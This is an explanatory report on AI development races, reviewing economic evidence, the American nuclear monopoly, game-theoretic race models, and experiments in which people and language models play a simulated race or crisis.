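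Drug companies can often patent different molecules for the same disease, and a rival's discovery shows them which approaches are promising. In a winner-takes-all race, by contrast, a rival's success makes a company's own work worthless. Even in an industry famous for its patents, a model that assumed a single prize would have got both the companies' incentives and their spending wrong.

There is better evidence of racing in the disk drive industry, where companies competed to store more data in the same space. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This fits a model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which the leader gains less from a new product because the new product takes sales from the leader's existing one.

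Lerner's result held after he controlled for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance, and companies entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers and when there were many new entrants. Rivals should matter less in those situations, so this supports the idea that companies were responding to each other. However, a company that is behind can also improve faster because the leader has shown that something is possible.

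Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate the reasons why established disk-drive makers adopted new technology later than newcomers. He modeled their decisions between 1981 and 1998 and calculated what they would have done if new products had not taken sales from their old ones. In the version published in 2017, this loss of sales alone explains at least 57% of the delay. But the figure comes from a counterfactual simulation, so it depends on Igami's assumptions about how companies plan ahead.

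These studies cover how companies race, but not what the winner gains. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) examines this by comparing companies that narrowly won a patent race with companies that narrowly lost. When a race is close enough, luck largely decides who wins, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A simple comparison of all winners and losers would be misleading, because better companies win more often and would have done well anyway. The narrow winners later innovated more than the narrow losers, and their later work stayed closer to the subject of the patent.

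This is good evidence that arriving first has some lasting effect, but a patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude others for years. A company that is first to train a more capable AI system gets no such right, and its rivals can build something similar as soon as they work out how.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had no patent to protect its lead in building the atomic bomb. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks.

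Predictions of how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research for the American government, warned in September 1944 that another country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might take as long as twenty years. In 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. It repeated these dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test.

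Groves had relied partly on a belief that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore, but it got uranium from Czechoslovakia, occupied eastern Germany and its own territory. Spies also helped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

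The American success also led the Soviet Union to expand its own bomb project, which had been small during the war. Two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a huge new programme. A forecast based on Soviet progress up to the summer of 1945 would have missed this expansion. Richardson's equations include a reaction to a rival's arms, but nobody could have estimated the strength of that reaction from earlier data, because no country had ever faced a rival with a nuclear bomb.

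The gains from the United States' lead are harder to measure. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week. Later gains were disappointing. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more cooperative at a conference in London in September 1945, but they conceded nothing. The Soviet Union later rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. During the blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs.

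The lead was also smaller than it looked. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union.

The bomb may still have deterred some Soviet actions. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, for example, and Stalin might have taken more risks if the United States had had no nuclear weapons. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that the American monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. That seems plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what Stalin would have done otherwise.

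The four-year American nuclear monopoly doesn't show the most that a lead can be worth, because the American government chose not to use the bomb against the Soviet Union or openly threaten to. A more ruthless government might have gained more from it, or might have started a war it could not win with 50 bombs.

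## Mathematical models of AI races

Nobody has finished a race to build very powerful AI, so researchers can't estimate the value of winning one from past cases. Most instead assume a prize, a danger and a set of rivals, and use game theory to work out how the rivals would behave. In most of these models, competition makes developers take more risks. The models differ on whether rivals would slow down for fear of a disaster that would hurt both winners and losers.

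### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ that represents its skill, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

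The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both teams take complete safety precautions, their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the stronger team wins. But the weaker team could take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.6, and the stronger team could respond by cutting its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

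If everyone knows everyone's capability, the gap between the best two teams, Δ, determines the winner's safety. To match a leader with safety s, the second team has to accept safety of s − Δ, and that is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

In the example, Δ is 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the leader can therefore set safety no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

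If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also lowers the team's payoff by ε if it would have won anyway. Each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of that, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

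The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, including the case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

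Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability chooses its precautions for the average case. Once it learns that it is weak, it takes more risk, and a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. But in the last row, where skill and enmity are both low, the race is safer when teams know about their rivals than when they know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

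Teams in this model are more careful if they fear a disaster more, though this is hard to see from the notation. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −9. If we rescale these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and winning 1, losing is worth 0.9, which is an enmity of 0.1. With two fully informed teams and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is 5%, down from 42% when a disaster is no worse than losing.

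### Whether waiting lowers the danger

Later models give conflicting results about shared disasters, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a lab has a rival that will race whatever the lab does. If the lab also races and there is no disaster, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If it waits, it wins nothing. The lab loses 1,000 in a disaster whether or not it races, and the chance of a disaster is 20% if only the rival races.

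| Chance of disaster if the lab races too | Value of racing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160 | −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 |
| 30% | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −265 | −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 |

In the first row, the lab should race even though it expects to lose 160. Waiting would not make it any safer, so the expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it races or waits, and cancels out of the comparison however large the disaster is.

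In the second row, the lab's own racing makes a disaster more likely, and the lab should wait. The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, racing stops being worthwhile once it adds about 3.8 percentage points to the risk. If the loss is 10,000, it stops being worthwhile once it adds 0.4 points.

Both rows assume that the rival never reacts. If the rival responded by waiting too, and this removed the danger, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than any value in the table.

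A model's results also depend on who is assumed to suffer the disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only developers who skip safety procedures risk losing their gains. If that were true here, a lab that waited would lose nothing in a disaster.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that waiting makes nobody safer. The paper, first posted in December 2025, is about two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Whichever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

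leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the AGI, π is the chance that it works safely, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, and I is the cost of deployment. S is the follower's share of the benefits, a share that Tan assumes is about zero.

The term (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safe AGI is 80%, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then better than following if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if the AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 10,000, the top of the region rises to about 2,500 and the bottom stays at 12.5. Tan concludes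 that a smaller disaster would not frighten countries into stopping, unless it led them to change the payoffs.

The algebra is right, but it depends on using the same π in both lines. Tan assumes that if a country holds back, its rival deploys at that moment with the same chance of catastrophe. Yet in Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research, so both countries would be safer if both waited. Tan leaves this benefit out of the comparison by treating the rival's acceleration as given. That may be realistic late in a race between countries that don't trust each other, but it is an assumption about the rival, not a result of the model.

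If each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the loss from a catastrophe affects the decision again, and fear of that loss speeds up the race. If a country thinks its AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe, a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 adds 50 to the value of deploying first. With the other numbers above, the country would deploy even a worthless AGI, just to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

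Tan's remedies are demanding. Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region, but in the example the loser would need about 49% of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also adds prize-sharing, to the Armstrong model. Alternatively, the leader could put up a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one country to remove the problem fully. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

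### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result because a state in their model reduces the danger by pausing. Two states each decide whether to pause or race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

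Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but also raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, a state should pause too once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
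- If the rival races, a state should pause only once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

The second threshold is much higher because the rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone lowers the risk only from 15% to 12%. Between the two thresholds, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival prefers to cut corners and try to overtake.

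Armstrong's model already covers disasters worse than losing the race's prize, although Roussel and colleagues present them as a departure from it. The rescaling above shows that they are cases of low enmity. The bigger difference is that a state in Roussel and colleagues' model has only two choices, while Armstrong's teams can reduce their precautions gradually.

In the model's "pause", one of the two states still gets superintelligence, and does so safely, whereas in a real moratorium neither would. If stopping left both states no better off than the loser of a race, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. The right figure is probably below 5.7, since most governments would surely prefer the present situation to losing, but the model doesn't include the present situation as an outcome.

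The authors base the 15% on their reading of surveys of AI researchers. They also argue that states are coming to see loss of control as worse, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe is 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND had already modelled the race as a trade-off between a first-mover advantage and shared dangers. Tan reports that in their model, too, cooperation becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage. He attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because they model the choice before a race begins and he models a race already under way.

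### Rivals who respond to each other

In all these models, each side makes one decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

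Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both companies always go at full speed. In "pacing", a leader may slow down and let its rival catch up, after which both keep level with safety research. Which pattern is stable depends on the rate of disaster that racing would bring:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

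A company that paces itself slows down to keep level with safety research, which moves at a fraction g of the company's possible speed. It gives up a fraction 1 − g of its possible progress and loses (1 − g)α in growth. If its rival also slows down, it avoids (1 − g)β of harm from the rival's progress, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the net loss is 0.5 if both companies slow down and 1 if the rival keeps racing. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, these losses fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the company gives up less progress to keep level with it.

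The fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain these companies, even though they care only about their own profits. A leader that slows down lowers the danger, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down as well. But if capabilities are already too far beyond what safety research can handle, the companies prefer to keep racing because safety research would take too long to catch up.

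Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about secrecy. If a company's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival notices, so a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.6, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is at most 0.09 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9, it is sustainable with a delay of up to 0.61.

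The two results are compatible because the teams use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only respond by choosing fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use information about a rival to detect cheating and respond to it. For a government considering whether AI companies should disclose unreleased systems, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic, since companies change their plans all the time.

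### Three labs and a calibrated race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs race than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

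| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute about shared disasters. The labs still act separately and ignore the losses they might cause each other, but the risk of a shared catastrophe slows them enormously because each fears for its own future. In this model, the prize for speed outweighs that effect.

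Gan measures this by how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept the delay. The required reduction is 0.25 percentage points under the common rule and 8.3 points for a racing lab. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the other labs' losses and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

If a single lab adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%.

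None of the numbers in the calibration comes from observing how labs respond to their rivals. Several are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules | 40% | AI Futures Project; Gan represents the rules as a 12-month pause |
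| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Research share when racing | 50% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| Advantage of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5 | Fitted so that labs choose the 50% research share |
| Speed of learning about safety | Cuts danger by about 64% a year | Fitted to the 40% |

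The 18 months for racing labs is therefore an input, so it isn't evidence for the model. The model does produce the 69 months, but from an extreme counterfactual. The research share under the common rule is about 800 times smaller than the one Gan used for calibration, and nobody knows whether the same equations would hold at that level. The version with a 12-month limit requires less extrapolation.

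Gan calls the numbers illustrative and tests many alternatives. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of the prize makes labs choose the assumed racing speed.

The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first start to count the losses their research could cause others, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them.

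### What arriving first is worth

Each model needs assumptions about the winner's reward, how long a lead lasts, whether rivals can copy the leader's AI, and whether the winner can control what it has built.

| Model | Reward for winning | How long a lead matters | Can the loser copy? | Does the winner control its AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Worth e more than a rival's success | The first AI ends the race | No | With a probability equal to its safety level |
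| Tan | Nearly everything | The first deployment ends the race | No | More likely after longer research |
| Roussel and colleagues | From nothing extra to everything | The first superintelligence ends the race | Only as a smaller reward for winning | Always after a pause, 85% of the time after racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits while ahead | Until the rival catches up | No, but it can catch up | Safely, while safety research keeps up |
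| Gan | Better odds of a commercial prize | Until the prize is won | Only if labs publish everything at once | Assumed, if they survive the period |

These assumptions matter more in some models than in others. In Gan's model, if a lead counts for half as much, the racing labs' research share falls from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In Roussel's model, letting the loser keep 30% of the winner's benefits lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. But in the example for Tan's model, giving the loser a fifth of the prize only raises the point at which a country wants to lead from 12.5 to about 21. Tan's pessimistic conclusion depends much less on the winner taking everything than on the claim that waiting makes nobody safer.

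### The argument over a decisive advantage

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that the winner takes everything became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. A government that holds these beliefs may accept great danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

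*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs, and then criticises, the argument that AGI could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. On this argument, AGI could do most or all work, and huge numbers of copies could speed up science and the economy. The country could then turn its much better technology and much larger economy into military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one before anybody catches up.

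They object that a real rival would probably be just slightly behind, though very advanced AI might well dominate a country that has only today's AI. They also argue that if AI improves gradually, no single step need be decisive, and that military power depends on having large numbers of weapons, which AI can't produce quickly while robotics lags behind.

The leader may struggle to get far enough ahead. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than leading. A rival can also train its own system on the outputs of the leader's (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, while stopping a determined state would take level 5. A country that expects to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data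 centres first.

These are good reasons to doubt that finishing first guarantees domination, but they don't rule domination out. A stolen model helps only a country that can run and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that diminishing returns to computing power might not stop a lead from growing if AI systems find much more efficient ways to train their successors. The threat of sabotage makes a decisive lead less likely, but it also makes the race more dangerous.

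*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence because of AGI. The four-year American nuclear monopoly brought few diplomatic concessions, so even a clear lead in a powerful technology doesn't guarantee domination. Even without military domination, a lead might matter a great deal economically. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, models how a temporary lead could turn into lasting economic dominance.

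Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show why the size of the advantage matters. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither races than if both do. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for its extra danger.

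That change alone doesn't solve the dilemma, because each country still does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Their doubts about a decisive advantage could matter more, because if racing alone were worth less than 3, neither country would want to break a mutual pause. They also argue that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race, which the table can't represent because it treats the two choices as independent.

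### What the theorems establish and what could be measured

The theorems in these papers show what follows from their assumptions. Tan proves that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between leading and following if the catastrophe is equally likely either way. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a high enough risk makes permanent racing unstable if companies can slow down, observe each other and respond. Both results can be correct because their assumptions differ. Neither proves that its assumptions hold for the United States and China, or for any two companies.

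Researchers could now measure some of the quantities these models assume. They could record how many months rivals take to match each leading model, and how much time distillation saves them. Sales figures would show whether customers stay with the first company to offer a new ability, so Gan could use them to estimate a value for a head start instead of fitting it to an assumed speed. Companies could also disclose how they divide their computing power, or let outside evaluators measure the delay between developing a capability and deploying it.

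It is much harder to measure how likely a catastrophe is, or how much one developer's restraint would reduce that likelihood. Whether the lab in the earlier example should race or wait depends on the size of that reduction, and a difference of a few percentage points, too small to detect from any existing record, is enough to change the answer.

The models also assume that players calculate their best response, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices in a laboratory version of the race depended on the state of the competition and not on the level of risk.

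Evidence that countries or companies are racing doesn't favour any one of these models. Tan points out that the AI race between America and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning about extinction, and considers this consistent with the suicide region. But Roussel's model also predicts a race if governments don't yet think a catastrophe would be bad enough to hold back, and Fudenberg and Koh's does if companies think the risk is low. A better test would be how developers respond when they come to believe the danger is greater. In Tan's model they carry on, or speed up if they distrust their rival's safety work, while in the other two they eventually slow down. Several heads of American AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported slowing down, but a public statement is easy to make, and a real test would need records of how fast their companies actually developed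 AI.

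## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Race models assume that people make their best move. Researchers can test this by paying people to play a race against each other. In 2026 a second group had language models play the same game, which gives some idea of whether language models could stand in for human decision makers.

### The game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also pays more points immediately:

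| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of a setback.

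If both players always choose safe, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At 60% and 90%, both would gain from an agreement to be safe, but each would be tempted to break it. For example, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses unsafe once while the other always chooses safe wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points.

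The 90% version also gives players an odd incentive to lose the race. Against a rival who always chooses unsafe, a player who also always chooses unsafe can expect 7 points. A player who chooses safe in the first round and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and collects about 17 points without any risk.

### How people played

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished the experiment. The main tests, announced in advance, were whether people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and whether their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, would predict their choices. Neither the risk level nor willingness to gamble made a detectable difference. People chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time in a 10% version that Domingos and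 Han added after seeing how people played the other two.

The clearest pattern in further analysis was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen unsafe as when the rival had not, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Part of this could come from pairs who were reckless throughout, rather than from one player reacting to the other. The analysis that Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. It finds that when a player is level with the rival and has just chosen safe, the rival's unsafe choice multiplies the odds by only 1.3, instead of 1.9, and the remaining effect could be due to chance. The second round would give a better test of whether players react to each other, because the rival's first move can't be a reaction to anything the player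 did, but the published analyses combine the second round with later ones.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first move. After players had chosen unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so a player's position partly reflects their earlier unsafe choices.

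The experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. Only the pairing of players was random. Domingos and Han ran the three risk levels on different dates between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% risk level but only 23% at the 60% level. Nationality didn't clearly predict players' choices, but the difference between 64% and 56% is still weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

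### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models played the game against copies of themselves. The title describes them as frontier models, but five are small, cheap ones. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The table shows how often the five small language models and the people chose the unsafe option. The first row comes from Domingos and Han's model, in which simulated players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

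| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players who copy success | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People did not behave like the simulated players. Domingos and Han could match the human results only by making the simulated players' copying much more random. Because they adjusted the randomness to fit those results, the match is weak evidence that people learn this way.

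GPT-5.4-nano's choices come closest to people's at every risk level, but it seems to make them differently. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much the program relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance when the program predicted people's choices, but only 7% when it predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was much closer to people on this measure, at 51%, but it chose unsafe in only 22% of the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people.

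Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% over the first five rounds implies that it almost never chose unsafe at 60% either. Two players who could sign a binding agreement would make the same choices, so this is a sensible way to play against a copy of oneself. But an analyst who used Opus 5 to predict how people would react to a rise in maximum risk from 10% to 60% would expect unsafe choices to fall by nearly 100 percentage points, whereas the difference among the people in the experiment was 8 points.

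The models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Every Opus 5 game fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Better models may not vary more, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Running one model a thousand times could therefore give a very narrow range of results because the model is consistent, so the range wouldn't show how certain we can be about people.

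Giving each copy of a language model a different personality could add variety, but the analyst's choice of personalities would then largely determine the result. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played.

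It is also uncertain whether the models understood the race. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test, which 27 failed. Pham and colleagues gave a longer test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models would probably do much better, but a test on Qwen can't show that.

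### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. This is a weak test of the theory that extra competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round and the instructions also changed with the number of companies. Each combination of model, risk level and group size also had only ten races.

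GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which looks like fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the executives as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, to 50% when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were ahead because they had already made more unsafe choices.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

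Researchers have also compared people and language models in simulated international crises. The best comparison with experts is still an early one, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same crisis.

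GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not detectably change their choices. In the AI race, a short description of an executive can change nearly every choice the models of 2026 make, which is almost the opposite fault.

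This study is especially useful for judging counterfactuals because Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied parts of the crisis, which let them check whether a change had the same effect on people and on models. Both groups reacted to whether China wanted to escalate, and neither reacted detectably to the accuracy of a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5 reacted to how well the weapon's crew was trained, but the experts and the two newer models did not. With 48 human teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

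Other early studies had no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each controlled eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated at the start. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a planner's forecast could change with the choice of model. Models in that study were most aggressive when they played the United States.

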